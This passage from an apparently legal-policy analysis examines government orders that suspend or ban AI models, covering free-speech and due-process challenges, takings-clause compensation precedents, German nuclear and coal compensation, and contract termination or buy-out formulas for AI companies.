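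The court would then look at the government's reason. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the Supreme Court let New York close a bookshop that customers were using for prostitution, because the closure had nothing to do with the books. An order against a model that breaks into computers is similar, except that the model does its damage by producing text. A court would probably ask whether the order served an important purpose unrelated to suppressing ideas, and whether it restricted much more speech than necessary. The Supreme Court used roughly this test when it upheld the TikTok law in 2025. Lutnick's letter would be vulnerable on the second question, because it covered questions about chest pain as well as requests for attack code. If the government objected to a model's political opinions, it would almost certainly lose.

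An order that stops speech in advance is also a prior restraint. Mark and Scher distinguish "classic" prior restraints, which the government can justify only by showing a direct, immediate and irreparable threat, from licensing systems, which courts allow if they include procedural safeguards. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court set out those safeguards for film censors, who had to decide quickly, go to court promptly and prove their case there. An open-ended shutdown that the company must sue to challenge has none of these safeguards. If a court treated a model's output as speech, this could be the company's best argument for a quick hearing.

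A company can also claim that officials used a lawful power to punish it for what it said. Lin found good evidence of this in the Pentagon case. Officials had complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and days before calling the company a threat, Hegseth had considered declaring it essential to national security. The Washington judges noted that the Pentagon had tolerated years of Anthropic's advocacy and cut ties only when they could not agree on a contract. Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) questions whether refusing a customer's terms is speech at all. It probably isn't, but Anthropic had also criticised the Pentagon publicly, so both courts had to decide whether the refusal or the criticism had provoked the government. A company challenging a shutdown would need similar evidence of motive, which would be hard to find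 in a letter that gives no reasons.

### Secret evidence

The government must normally show a company the unclassified evidence before labeling it a security risk. In *Ralls v. Committee on Foreign Investment* (2014), the D.C. Circuit ruled for a Chinese-owned company that the president had ordered to give up wind farms near a US Navy site, because the company had not seen that evidence. In August 2026, the court applied the rule to Hesai, which the Pentagon had listed as a "Chinese military company". Judges can read classified evidence privately.

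The drone maker DJI challenged its place on the same list. According to Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, DJI lost its due process claim but won on the ground that the Pentagon's decision was arbitrary. That argument rests on the Administrative Procedure Act, so an operator facing an export order generally could not use it.

The government had little need for secrecy in the designation case, since it eventually filed its whole record publicly, but Anthropic first saw the factual basis for the designation during the lawsuit. In June, officials described the jailbreak to Anthropic only verbally. They had good reason to keep the details from the public, since attackers could use them, but not from the company that had to fix the flaw. If some of the evidence was classified, the government may have had a lawful way to share it, because Anthropic had received a Top Secret facility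 clearance after 18 months of vetting.

Evidence is harder to disclose when it would expose a source, as with an intercepted message showing that foreign spies were using a model. In *ZZ* (2013), a case about a man whom Britain had refused to admit on security grounds, the EU's Court of Justice held that even then the state must disclose at least the essence of its reasons. If an AI company were told only that a foreign group had misused its model, it could still check its accounts and suspend the likely culprits.

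### Conditions for resuming service

A hearing is of little use to a company that doesn't know what it has to prove. Maldonado observes that the government and Anthropic settled the June dispute through private letters, without publishing a standard for what had triggered the order or what had satisfied officials. She proposes written notice, time to repair the fault, a chance to respond and a right of appeal. She also wants a standard severity scale for jailbreaks, modelled on the public system that security researchers use to catalogue software flaws. Officials would still make the judgment, but a company could use the scale to argue that its jailbreak was minor.

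Maldonado would also require the government to show, before restricting an American hosted model, that open-weight or foreign models cannot already do the same thing. This is worth examining at a hearing, but an emergency order should not depend on it, because comparing models takes time, as Anthropic's tests showed. Even if two models can do the same task, one that succeeds nine times in ten is more dangerous than one that succeeds once in ten.

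Without published conditions, officials can also ask for more than the danger justifies. For example, Anthropic's promise to work on protocols for future models had little to do with the jailbreak in Fable 5. Officials may not know on the first evening what repair is needed, but a law could give them a week to write down what the company must show, and end the order if they miss that deadline.

### Review before or after

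The EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance normally gives a company at least ten working days to be heard before an authority acts against its product. The AI Act extends the regulation's procedural rights to providers of general-purpose models. The authority must state its exact grounds and explain how to appeal. In urgent cases it can act first, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the measure. The Italian regulator took a similar approach to ChatGPT in 2023, when its order took effect immediately and gave OpenAI twenty days to report the steps it had taken. American officials can also act first in urgent cases, but in other cases an American company cannot count on a fixed number of days to respond.

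The best argument for acting first is that a mistaken suspension is usually easier to reverse than a successful attack. Chicago's inspectors could not have restored the poultry after destroying it, but an operator whose system is suspended keeps the weights and can load the model again. The hospital may not recover as easily if patients are harmed while the triage assistant is offline.

The argument for prior review is that a temporary order can become final in practice. A company that loses money every day the order is in force has a strong reason to accept the government's terms before a judge can rule, as Anthropic did in June. Officials who expect companies to settle have less reason to check their evidence carefully.

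Requiring a judge's approval, but not a full hearing, would meet much of both concerns. Federal courts can already issue a temporary restraining order within hours, without hearing the other side, if the applicant swears that irreparable harm is imminent. The order expires after 14 days unless the court extends it or the other side agrees to a longer period. Anthropic's draft bill also requires a judge's approval before the government acts, whereas California's plan leaves the developer to challenge the action in court afterwards.

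A judge who hears only the government's side of a technical dispute will probably approve most requests, but officials would have to give sworn written reasons, and the expiry date would force a proper hearing within weeks. If a danger leaves no time even to telephone a judge, the law could let officials act alone and apply to the court the next day. They should not be able to revoke a licence permanently in the same way, because once a suspension has taken the model offline, there is time to hear the company first.

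## When the law requires compensation

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation. The government must pay for land it seizes to build a road, but it is less clear whether it must pay when it leaves a company's property in place and bans the most profitable use of it. No court has ruled on this for the shutdown of an AI model. The precedents suggest that an American company would rarely win. German electricity companies, by contrast, received a total of about €2.4 billion in compensation after their government ordered nuclear plants to close.

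An American court would ask whether the company lost anything that counts as property, how much of that property's value is gone, and whether the company could reasonably have expected to keep it. The government may not have to pay if it acted to address a public danger, and compensation is harder to win for a short shutdown than for a permanent one.

### Whether a model is property

In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Constitution protects intangible property such as trade secrets if state law recognises it, as Missouri law did in this case. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on safety and environmental data that it had to give the Environmental Protection Agency in order to sell pesticides. The agency wanted to publish some of the data and use it to assess competitors' products.

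Musser (2026) explains in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* that AI companies rely heavily on trade secret law because no other kind of intellectual property law protects a model's weights. Copyright requires a human author, but a mathematical training process produces the weights. Patents cover only specific inventions.

*Monsanto* is less useful against a shutdown than against forced disclosure. A trade secret is valuable because competitors don't have it, and although Anthropic lost the use of Fable 5 under the June order, nobody learned the model's weights as a result. xAI is challenging a California law that does require disclosure, by making developers publish summaries of their training data. It claims that the law takes its trade secrets, but in March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law because xAI had not shown that such general disclosures threatened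 any. Even if xAI wins its appeal, a company whose model the government has only shut down will need a different argument.

The company could point to its customer contracts, which courts also treat as property. But in *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), the Supreme Court denied compensation to a buyer who had contracted for cheap steel before the government requisitioned the mill's entire output for the war. The Court held that the government had taken the steel, not the contract. The vendor of the triage assistant would have the same problem if the government shut down the model it rents.

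The developer of an open-weight model has an even weaker claim, because publishing a trade secret ends the property right in it.

Some scholars object to treating trade secrets as constitutional property. Kapczynski argues that trade secret law used to be about fair competition and commercial morality, but that companies can now claim almost any confidential information as a secret. The Supreme Court, however, still cites *Monsanto* with approval and shows no sign of changing its position.

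### When all the value is gone

David Lucas owned two beachfront lots in South Carolina when the state banned building on them in 1988. A trial court found that the ban had made the lots worthless. In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a state must compensate the owner when it deprives land of all economically beneficial use, however good its reasons, unless property or nuisance law already prohibited that use.

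The Court limited the *Lucas* rule to land, so it would not cover an AI model that a ban made worthless. The Court wrote that owners of other property should know that new regulation might make it "economically worthless". Its example was a federal ban on selling eagle feathers, for which the government owed traders nothing. Legal Planet's *On This Date in History* (2020) calls *Lucas* a "false dawn" for property-rights advocates.

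One appeals judge has applied the total-loss rule to trade secrets. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), the First Circuit struck down a Massachusetts law that required tobacco companies to disclose their ingredients. One judge in the two-judge majority reasoned that disclosure destroys a secret completely. The other thought the rule applied only to land, but ruled for the companies on other grounds.

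The government generally has to pay if it takes property for its own use, whether or not the property is land. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), it had to pay for raisins it required growers to hand over. During the Second World War, it took over coal mines to prevent a strike and later had to compensate an owner. It also ordered gold mines to close so that miners and equipment could go to more urgent work, but in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining* (1958), the Supreme Court held that it owed the gold companies nothing. On this reasoning, an order to give the Pentagon a copy of Fable 5's weights could cost the government far more than an order to stop serving the model.

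### What the company could expect

If neither of these rules applies, courts use a looser test from *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978). The owner of Grand Central Terminal wanted to build an office tower on top of it, and the city refused permission because the station was a landmark. The Supreme Court considered the economic impact of the refusal, how far it interfered with what the owner had reasonably expected when investing, and the character of the government's action. It ruled for the city, partly because the owner could still run the station at a profit.

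The economic impact depends on what the court compares the loss with. Fable 5 earned nothing during the shutdown, but Anthropic's older models stayed available. Courts usually consider the property as a whole, so the same order looks less severe for a company with many products than for a company with only one.

The character of the action matters because a general rule spreads its burden across an industry, while a seizure places it on one owner. The June order falls between the two because it named a single company but left it in possession of its models.

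Anthropic would have had a respectable argument about its expectations. The president had just disclaimed any mandatory licence for developing frontier models, and the United States had no clear, public process for restricting access to a model, according to the Atlantic Council. The country had nearly had a specific export control on model weights, but the Trump administration rescinded the rule containing it in May 2025, according to Harvard Law Review.

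The government could argue that exporters should always expect sudden restrictions. In *Chang v. United States* (1988), American engineers lost their contracts with a Libyan oil company because of US sanctions. An appeals court denied them compensation because it was well known that relations with Libya were getting worse. This argument is stronger when applied to Anthropic's foreign customers than to its American ones.

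Government encouragement doesn't necessarily entitle a company to compensation. In the early 1970s, officials encouraged Allied-General Nuclear Services to build a plant for reprocessing nuclear fuel. The company spent more than $200 million before later administrations stopped the project for fear of spreading nuclear weapons. Allied-General lost its claim for compensation in 1988 because the court held that nobody has a right to use property in a way that endangers the public. An AI company that builds a powerful model with official support could also be denied compensation on these grounds.

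### Warnings and promises

A government can reduce future claims by warning companies that it may withdraw permission. The *Monsanto* ruling depended on what the law provided when the company submitted its data.

| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law provided | Could the company claim? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | No promise about how the EPA would use it | No |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | A guarantee of confidentiality for trade secrets | Yes |
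| After 30 September 1978 | Notice that the EPA could use and disclose it | No |

The Court reasoned that Monsanto had accepted the later terms in return for permission to sell pesticides. An AI licence that listed the grounds for suspension would have a similar effect. In *Mitchell Arms v. United States* (1993), the government had suspended an importer's permits for semi-automatic rifles. The company lost its takings claim because its expectation of selling the rifles in America came from the permits, which the government controlled.

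A warning about new regulation is most useful to a company before it has spent its money. California's training-data law covers models released since January 2022, well before the state passed it. Sokhansanj (2026) argues in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* that this retroactive reach could strengthen a takings claim. A shutdown law would be safer from such claims if it applied mainly to models that companies had not yet trained.

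Giving owners early warning of a restriction does not always defeat their claims for compensation. In *Palazzolo v. Rhode Island* (2001), the Supreme Court refused to bar a landowner's claim merely because he had acquired the land after the state restricted it. Otherwise a legislature could escape the Takings Clause by passing a harsh law and waiting for the property to change hands. Some scholars also think the government cannot require companies to give up constitutional rights in exchange for a licence.

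Commerce Secretary Lutnick reserved the right to restore the June controls, so if he shuts down Fable 5 again, Anthropic will find it harder to argue that it could not have expected the shutdown.

### Danger, war and emergency

In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), a brewer lost most of the value of his brewery when Kansas banned the manufacture of alcohol. The Supreme Court held that a state that bans a use of property because it harms public health, morals or safety has not taken the property.

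In *Lucas*, the Court recognised that a government can describe almost any restriction as preventing harm. South Carolina could say that its building ban protected the coast from damage, or that it gave the public a nature reserve. The Court therefore required the state to show that existing law already prohibited what Lucas wanted to build. It gave the example of a nuclear plant that turns out to sit on an earthquake fault. The government could order the plant's removal without paying, because nobody ever had a right to run one there.

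The Court also told judges to consider how much harm the owner's activity threatens, how valuable the activity is to society, and how easily the owner or the government could avoid the harm in some other way. These factors can be applied readily to AI. If a new classifier can block a jailbreak within two weeks, the danger may justify a two-week suspension without payment, but hardly a permanent ban without payment.

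In wartime, the government has more freedom to destroy private property without paying for it. In *United States v. Caltex (Philippines), Inc.* (1952), oil companies sought compensation for terminals that the US Army had demolished in Manila in December 1941, as Japanese troops were entering the city. The government paid for the fuel and vehicles that the army had used or destroyed, but not for the terminals. The Supreme Court upheld the refusal because the army had destroyed the terminals only to keep the enemy from using them.

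The Court cited the Great Fire of London in 1666 to show what can happen when officials fear liability. The lord mayor reportedly would not order forty wooden houses demolished because he feared that the owners would sue him, and half the city burned. An official deciding whether to stop a model during a cyberattack should not have to weigh the risk of being sued.

Justice Douglas, who dissented, agreed that the army had been right to destroy the terminals but thought taxpayers should bear the cost. His view has the advantage of separating the decision to act from the question of who pays. The mayor feared paying out of his own pocket, and a public fund would have removed that fear.

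### The argument over TikTok

In 2024 Congress required ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, to sell the app or lose the American market. TikTok argued that this was a taking. The most developed case against paying it has six premises:

1. The total-loss rule protects only land, so a court must weigh the *Penn Central* factors.
2. The old exceptions for dangerous property and national security survive, but only as reasons why an owner should have expected regulation.
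3. A company cannot reasonably expect to escape a ban if governments have long pursued the same aim and used similar means against similar businesses.
4. National security is an old aim, and banning a foreign app is much like banning an import. Companies have repeatedly failed to win compensation for import bans.
5. TikTok would lose everything it had in the United States, and its business elsewhere does not reduce that loss.
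6. When the loss is total but the expectation was weak, the expectation should decide the case. Otherwise the government would have to compensate drug dealers whenever it banned a new drug.

The third and fourth premises are too general. Governments have invoked national security against many industries and banned many products, so on this reasoning hardly any company could expect protection. The Supreme Court rejected a similarly broad argument in *Monsanto*, where the EPA claimed that federal law could override the company's property rights. The Court said that argument "proves too much" because it would leave the Takings Clause with no force. Tobacco companies also won when Massachusetts demanded their ingredient lists, even though tobacco was heavily regulated.

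One answer is to require the government to identify a specific security concern and explain how the ban addresses it. This would help if judges examined the explanation closely, but the D.C. Circuit's ruling on the Pentagon and Anthropic suggests they may not.

The same court had already rejected TikTok's takings claim in December 2024, on the narrower ground that ByteDance could sell the business, so the business had not lost all its value. The Supreme Court upheld the law a month later without deciding whether it was a taking. Neither ruling would help a government that bans a model without giving its owner a chance to sell it.

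### Temporary shutdowns

A government may owe compensation for a ban even after lifting it. After a flood destroyed a church's campground, Los Angeles County barred the church from rebuilding. In *First English* (1987), the Supreme Court held that if such a ban is a taking, the government must pay for the time it was in force. A California court later ruled that the church had no claim because the ban protected people from floods.

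Lucas did get paid. ELR's *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992) records that South Carolina's highest court ordered the trial judge to calculate damages for the period in which he could not build. The state eventually bought the lots and sold them for development, which suggests that it valued keeping the beach empty less once it had to pay to do so.

Most temporary bans don't lead to compensation. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), planners stopped construction around Lake Tahoe for 32 months while they studied the effects of building there. The Supreme Court refused to treat this as a total loss, since the land would regain its value when the ban ended.

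That reasoning fits land better than AI. A building plot is still useful after 32 months, but competitors would probably have overtaken a frontier model long before then. A court that accepted this distinction might treat a suspension of a year or two as permanent.

### Three AI cases

No court has decided a case like any of these, so the answers are predictions from the precedents.

| | 19-day suspension of one model | Permanent ban on AI triage | Destruction of a dangerous model's weights |
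|---|---|---|---|
| Property | Customer contracts | The vendor's software and contracts | The weights |
| Value lost | A small share of the company's business | Nearly everything for the vendor, little for the model company | Everything the weights were worth |
| Expectations | Disputed | Weak, because governments regulate healthcare closely | Weak if the danger was foreseeable |
| Danger | Disputed | None | Serious |
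| Likely result | No payment | Probably no payment | No payment if destruction was necessary |

The suspension is the easiest case. Even if Anthropic was right about the jailbreak, it lost less than three weeks' revenue from part of its business. It also has practical reasons not to sue. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls Anthropic's settlement with the administration a "fragile truce".

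The triage ban is much harder on the vendor, which obeyed the law and built a safe product, but American courts have upheld similar bans. Video poker machines had been legal in South Carolina for decades when the state outlawed them in 1999. An appeals court held in 2007 that the state owed an operator nothing, because owners of business equipment must expect new regulation, especially in gambling. The vendor could argue that the rules for hospitals are more predictable than those for casinos, but it would probably lose. Its chances would improve if the government had promised a fixed period of operation or had taken over the software for a public triage service.

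Destroying the weights raises the closest question, because it is irreversible. In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), Virginia ordered owners to cut down red cedars that carried a disease harmful to nearby apple orchards. The Supreme Court did not require compensation for the loss of the trees. A government that destroyed a dangerous model would rely on this case and on *Caltex*.

The company could reply that the government didn't need to destroy the weights. Unlike an infected tree, which keeps spreading disease while it stands, a stored model does nothing until somebody runs it. The company could keep the weights encrypted and offline, and H.R. 9917 would require it to preserve them after a shutdown.

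The government's best argument against paying for a deleted model would be that somebody was about to steal it. The comparison with the oil terminals works only before the theft. Burning the terminals kept them from the Japanese army, but deleting a model that thieves have already copied takes it from the company and not from the thieves. If the government acted too late, or was wrong about the danger, the company would have a good argument for payment.

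### How a company gets paid

A takings claim against the federal government for more than $10,000 normally goes to the Court of Federal Claims in Washington under the Tucker Act. The company has six years to sue. It generally cannot use the claim to stop the government's action, because the constitutional remedy for a taking is payment.

The company also has to decide which suit to file first. The court cannot hear the claim if the company already has another suit pending over the same facts, so a company that first asks another court to lift an order may have to wait to ask for money. The company must also show that the official had authority to act. This is awkward if it has just argued that the order was illegal, but courts usually accept that an official who made a legal mistake while doing his job was still acting for the government.

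A company that wins its claim gets the market value of what the government took, plus interest. For a temporary taking, courts often award what it would have cost to rent the property. Nobody has established how to calculate the rent on a frontier model, and the government would argue that a model too dangerous to sell has little market value.

The money usually comes from the Judgment Fund, a standing federal appropriation, rather than from the agency that caused the loss. Officials therefore have less reason to delay a necessary shutdown for fear of the cost, as London's mayor is said to have done when asked to demolish houses during the Great Fire of 1666. But an official who orders an unnecessary shutdown doesn't have to find the money either.

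Congress could create a quicker procedure. Musser recommends giving AI companies a way to claim compensation outside federal court, like the arbitration in the pesticide law. The First Circuit struck down the entire Massachusetts tobacco law because it provided no way to compensate companies, whereas the Supreme Court let the pesticide law stand and told Monsanto to seek compensation first. (A government can also negotiate a payment or fix one in a contract before any dispute.)

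### Germany's nuclear plants

German law gives companies more protection when politicians simply change their minds. A 2002 law allowed each nuclear plant to generate a fixed amount of electricity before closing. In late 2010, Angela Merkel's government increased the amounts, which extended the plants' lives by about twelve years on average. In the summer of 2011, after the Fukushima disaster that March, parliament cancelled the increase and set fixed closing dates, the last at the end of 2022.

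E.ON, RWE and Vattenfall challenged Germany's nuclear phase-out law in the Federal Constitutional Court, which upheld most of it in December 2016. The court held that the closures were not an expropriation, because under German law an expropriation requires the state to acquire the property. It also held that parliament could respond to the public's changed attitude to nuclear risk, even though Fukushima had not revealed a new danger in German plants.

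The court nevertheless held that a lawful restriction can be disproportionate if the state does nothing to compensate for it. It protected the part of their 2002 electricity allotments that RWE and Vattenfall could no longer generate before the new closing dates. It also protected investments that some companies had made in their plants between 28 October 2010, when parliament approved the extension, and 16 March 2011, when the government announced its reversal. The court gave the companies no general right to the profits they had expected from the extension.

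Parliament's first attempt to fix the law failed, and in 2020 the court ordered it to try again. In March 2021, ten years after Fukushima, the government settled for about €2.43 billion. Vattenfall received €1.425 billion, RWE €880 million, EnBW €80 million and E.ON €42.5 million. Most of the money paid for electricity the companies could no longer generate.

A German court applying the same principles to a ban on AI triage would probably not compensate the vendor for lost future profits. It might award compensation for the unused part of a fixed-term licence, or for money the vendor spent after parliament had encouraged hospitals to use AI. American law has no clear equivalent, since a court that finds no taking awards nothing under the Takings Clause.

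The German companies still had to challenge shutdown orders promptly. E.ON separately sought about €380 million for a three-month shutdown that the authorities had ordered immediately after Fukushima. A court in Hanover rejected the claim in 2016 because E.ON had not challenged the order at the time. An AI company that complies with a shutdown order without challenging it could lose a later compensation claim for the same reason.

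### Claims by foreign owners

Investment treaties let a company from one country bring a claim against another country's government before international arbitrators, usually for expropriation or unfair treatment. Vattenfall belongs to the Swedish state, so it could use the Energy Charter Treaty to seek about €4.7 billion from Germany while the company's constitutional complaint was pending. E.ON and RWE could not, because they are German companies. The 2021 settlement ended Vattenfall's treaty claim as well.

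Whether an AI company has such a claim depends on where its owners are based and which government stops it. The United States has investment treaties with Poland and Romania but not with Germany, France or Britain. If Poland banned an American company's model, the company might have a claim that it would not have against Germany. The company would first have to prove that it had made an investment in Poland, which would be difficult if it served Polish users only from data centres abroad.

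Arbitrators also leave governments room to protect the public. In 2016 a tribunal rejected Philip Morris's claim against Uruguay over restrictions on cigarette packaging. Many newer treaties exempt measures that a government considers necessary for its essential security. A government could plausibly rely on that exemption after stopping a model that was attacking its power grid, but would struggle to justify relying on it after shutting down software that nurses use to rank patients.

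## Paying to end a right to operate

A government can avoid much of this litigation by setting the compensation in a contract or statute before a company deploys anything. If the government later changes its mind, it pays and the company stops, and nobody has to prove fault or a taking. Governments have ended arms contracts, road tolls and coal plants on similar terms, though they disagree about whether to pay a company for the profits it expected to earn.

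### Termination for convenience

The US government can end almost any of its purchasing contracts simply because it no longer wants them. The Congressional Research Service's *The Government's Broad Power to Terminate Procurement Contracts* (2025) traces this right to the end of the Civil War, when the government no longer needed military supplies it had ordered. The contracts did not mention a right to end them early, but the Supreme Court held that the government had one.

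The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for federal purchasing, now requires most contracts to include the government's right to terminate for convenience. Under FAR's *52.249-2 Termination for Convenience of the Government (Fixed-Price)* (2012), an official can end all or part of a contract after deciding that doing so is in the government's interest. Courts interpret that interest very broadly. The Congressional Research Service's *Terminating Contracts for the Government's Convenience* lists cases in which an agency had fallen out with the contractor or had decided to do the work itself.

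Suppose a federal agency agrees to pay the triage assistant's vendor a fixed $10 million to adapt the software for the agency's own hospitals. The agency ends the contract after the vendor has spent $4 million and would need another $4 million to finish. Under FAR's *Subpart 49.2* (2026), the vendor recovers the $4 million it spent, a fair profit on the work it has done, and the reasonable cost of winding up. The original price included $2 million of profit on $8 million of work, so a fair profit on half the work might be $1 million. The vendor does not get the other $1 million, because the regulation excludes "anticipatory profits".

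The vendor recovers less if it underestimated the job. If it needed another $8 million to finish, the whole contract would have cost it $12 million, a loss of $2 million on the $10 million price. The agency would then pay no profit and would multiply the $4 million already spent by the ratio of the price to the full cost, 10/12. The vendor would receive about $3.3 million plus the winding-up costs. Without this reduction, a vendor could avoid its loss at the taxpayer's expense.

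The government excludes future profit from the settlement because ending the contract does not breach it. By signing, the vendor accepted the government's right to end the contract, and the settlement is partly the price of that right. The government has to pay something, since a contract that one side could abandon for free would arguably not bind that side. If the government paid too little, fewer companies would bid, and those that did would charge more.

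AI subscriptions usually count as commercial services, for which the termination payment follows a simpler formula. The vendor gets the share of the price for the work it has done, plus reasonable charges resulting from the termination. A hospital system that cancels a monthly subscription in its seventh month may owe little beyond seven months' fees.

A contractor can claim its expected profits only if officials acted in bad faith or clearly abused their discretion, which is very hard to prove. One company succeeded after the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, gave part of the company's construction work to a competitor. An appeals board held that an agency may not terminate a contract simply to get a better price.

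The right also belongs to only one side. GAO, the audit office of Congress, points out that contractors cannot terminate for convenience.

Settlements can be slow, because a contractor under the fixed-price clause has a year to submit its claim. In 2026 the council that writes the FAR proposed cutting this to 90 days, according to Inside Government Contracts' *FAR Council Proposes 90 Day Deadline for Termination Settlement Proposals* (2026). The contractor would have to supply the same information, including settled claims from its subcontractors, in a quarter of the time, which could lead to more guesswork and disputes. A company that rents its model from another company, as the triage vendor does, would have to settle with that company first.

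Agencies generally have to set money aside for a possible termination when they sign a contract. For an ordinary one-year, fixed-price contract, the money for the work is enough, because the settlement, excluding winding-up costs, cannot exceed the contract price. Ending a contract is also usually cheaper than completing it. GAO reviewed weapons contracts that the Pentagon had ended and found that none would have been cheaper to complete.

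### A customer's right to leave

Termination for convenience ends only the government's own purchases. If the agency cancels its $10 million contract, private hospitals can keep using the triage assistant, and the vendor can sell it to more of them. The settlement is small because the government is giving up a service it was buying, and the vendor keeps its product and other customers.

A government that wants to stop everyone from using the assistant needs a law to end the vendor's contracts with other customers. A payment based on the federal contract would cover little of the vendor's loss. The gap is even larger for a frontier developer. Anthropic's 2025 agreement with the Pentagon had a ceiling of $200 million, a twentieth of the $4 billion that the hypothetical company discussed below has spent on a single model.

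Concessions are a closer comparison. A public authority lets a private company build and run infrastructure, such as a motorway or a water network, and earn its money back over decades. Ending the concession ends the company's business there, so the payment has to reflect more than the work done so far.

### Concessions in France and Britain

A French public authority can end a concession in the public interest even if the contract does not provide for it. The company can then claim its unrecovered investment and lost profit, unless the contract sets other compensation terms. In 2011 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, held that a public body cannot agree to pay clearly more than the company's loss.

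France used a similar power to end a contract for a digital system. In 2011 it hired a consortium called Ecomouv' to build and run an electronic toll for lorries. Protesters in Brittany attacked the roadside gantries in 2013, and the government suspended the toll before it had started, then cancelled the contract a year later. France's Court of Auditors put the compensation for Ecomouv' and its partners at about €958 million. The equipment worked well enough to go into service, but ministers no longer had the political support to switch it on. A government would be in the same position if it lawfully bought a safe AI system and then decided that the public would not accept it.

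Britain's standard contracts for privately financed hospitals, schools and roads also let the public authority end the contract without alleging fault. The authority must then repay the project's main lenders, cover the costs of redundancies and ending subcontracts, and compensate the shareholders. Depending on the contract, the shareholders receive either the market value of their stake or a sum that preserves the return they originally expected. Protecting the lenders from loss lowers the project's borrowing costs but makes it expensive for the authority to end the contract.

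Paying to end a contract can still save money. In 2014 an English hospital trust borrowed about £114 million to buy out the private contract for Hexham General Hospital. The trust expected to save about £3.5 million a year because it could borrow more cheaply than the company that owned the building.

### A price set by statute

Parliament can also give a government an option to buy out a whole industry on stated terms. Under Britain's Tramways Act of 1870, a local authority could compel a tram company to sell its line after 21 years, and every seven years after that. The authority had to pay the line's current value, with no allowance for past or future profits. The House of Lords held in an 1894 case about Edinburgh's trams that this meant the cost of building the line less depreciation. Companies knew the date and the formula before they laid any track. But a company approaching its twenty-first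 year had little reason to invest in its line, since it might never earn the money back.

The United States has a similar option over private hydroelectric dams. When a dam's federal licence expires, the government can take over the project if it gives two years' notice and pays the owner's net investment, up to the project's fair value, plus compensation for damage to connected property. The owner cannot claim for goodwill or expected revenue.

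Both options apply to assets that last for decades. An AI model may be out of date within two years, so an option that opened after 21 years would be useless, and the price would have to fall much faster. American procurement already uses a falling scale for multi-year contracts. FAR's *17.106-1 General* (2026) requires a limit on what an agency would pay to cancel the remaining years, and the limit falls as the work proceeds. In the regulation's example, start-up costs make up 10% of the price of a five-year contract. The limit is 7% of the price if the agency cancels before the second year, and it falls to 4%, 2% and 1% before each later year.

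### One company under four formulas

Suppose a company has invested $4 billion in a model and recovered $1 billion of it. It expects the model to earn $2 billion a year, after running costs, for three more years. Parliament then decides that the model must close, though the company is not at fault.

Paying the unrecovered cost is simple arithmetic: $4 billion less $1 billion leaves $3 billion.

Compensation for lost profit is harder to calculate, because money due in three years is worth less than money today. At a discount rate of 10%, the first year's $2 billion is worth $1.82 billion now, the second year's $1.65 billion and the third year's $1.50 billion, for a total of about $4.97 billion.

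The government should not add the two figures, because the company was going to recover its remaining $3 billion out of the $6 billion it expected to earn, and the sum would pay for the investment twice. A French court awarding both would have to subtract the investment from the expected earnings first. If the company writes off $1 billion a year, it has $1 billion of profit left each year, worth about $2.49 billion today. Adding the $3 billion investment brings the total to about $5.49 billion. This is still roughly half a billion dollars more than the business was worth, because the company gets its investment back at once instead of over three years.

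The last formula is a schedule of declining payments in the company's licence. Suppose the payment is $4 billion for a closure in the first year, $2.5 billion in the second, $1 billion in the third and nothing after that. If Parliament closes the model in the second year, the company gets $2.5 billion, regardless of what it has spent or hoped to earn.

| Formula | Payment | How a company could increase it | What an auditor must establish |
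|---|---|---|---|
| Unrecovered cost | $3 billion | Spend more, or charge other projects' costs to this model | What the company spent on the model, and how much it has recovered |
| Lost profit | About $4.97 billion | Forecast higher sales for longer | Future customers, prices, running costs and competitors |
| Unrecovered cost plus remaining profit | About $5.49 billion | Both of the above | Both of the above |
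| Declining schedule | $2.5 billion | Present an update as a new model to restart the schedule | The launch date, and whether an update counts as a new model |

The lost-profit figure is much less certain than it looks because it depends heavily on how long the model stays popular. If a competitor released a better model and took the company's customers after one year, the loss would be $1.82 billion. If the model stayed popular for five years, it would be $7.58 billion. The discount rate matters less, since doubling it to 20% lowers the original figure only to $4.21 billion. An auditor would therefore have to predict when a model will become obsolete, which even AI companies can't do reliably.

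The cost formula relies on existing records, but an AI company's costs are hard to assign to one model because the company can reuse its research discoveries and chips for the next one. American termination rules address a similar problem by excluding payment for materials or special equipment that the contractor can reasonably use elsewhere. If $1.5 billion of the invented company's unrecovered cost were for chips it could still use, the same principle would halve the payment to $1.5 billion.

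A payment schedule that declines over time suits AI best. An auditor could check the company's spending once, when the authority sets the first figure, and the government would know each year how much to keep in reserve. The company would know before investing how much of its money was at risk. The payment will sometimes be too high or too low, but both sides accept that possibility when they agree on the schedule. The licence would need a strict definition of a new model, because otherwise the company would release one to renew its protection whenever it ran low.

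### Applying a buy-out to AI

Musser's proposed claims procedure would pay AI companies after they had lost property. A buy-out would settle the amount beforehand, and it should cover only closures caused by a change of policy. If it also covered dangerous models, a company could profit by recklessly releasing a model that the government then had to buy out.

American contract law has a good remedy for cases where the government alleges a breach to avoid paying. If an agency ends a contract because it says the contractor failed, and a court later finds that there was no failure, the court treats the decision as a termination for convenience, and the agency has to pay on that basis. An AI law could apply the same rule to emergencies. Officials could shut down a model immediately without paying, but if a court later found that there had been no real danger, the company would get the compensation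 set in its schedule.

The law would also have to specify who gets paid. American settlements include the reasonable cost of ending subcontracts, so after a ban on AI triage the vendor could claim what it owed the model company for cancelling early. The hospital has no subcontract to claim under, so it would need a separate payment to retrain its staff.

### Germany's coal auctions

Germany's 2020 coal law set limits on the country's total coal capacity and invited the owners of hard-coal plants and some small lignite plants to bid for compensation in return for closing them. Each owner stated how much it wanted per megawatt. The regulator ranked the bids by how much carbon dioxide each closure would save per euro of compensation, and each winner received the amount it had bid.

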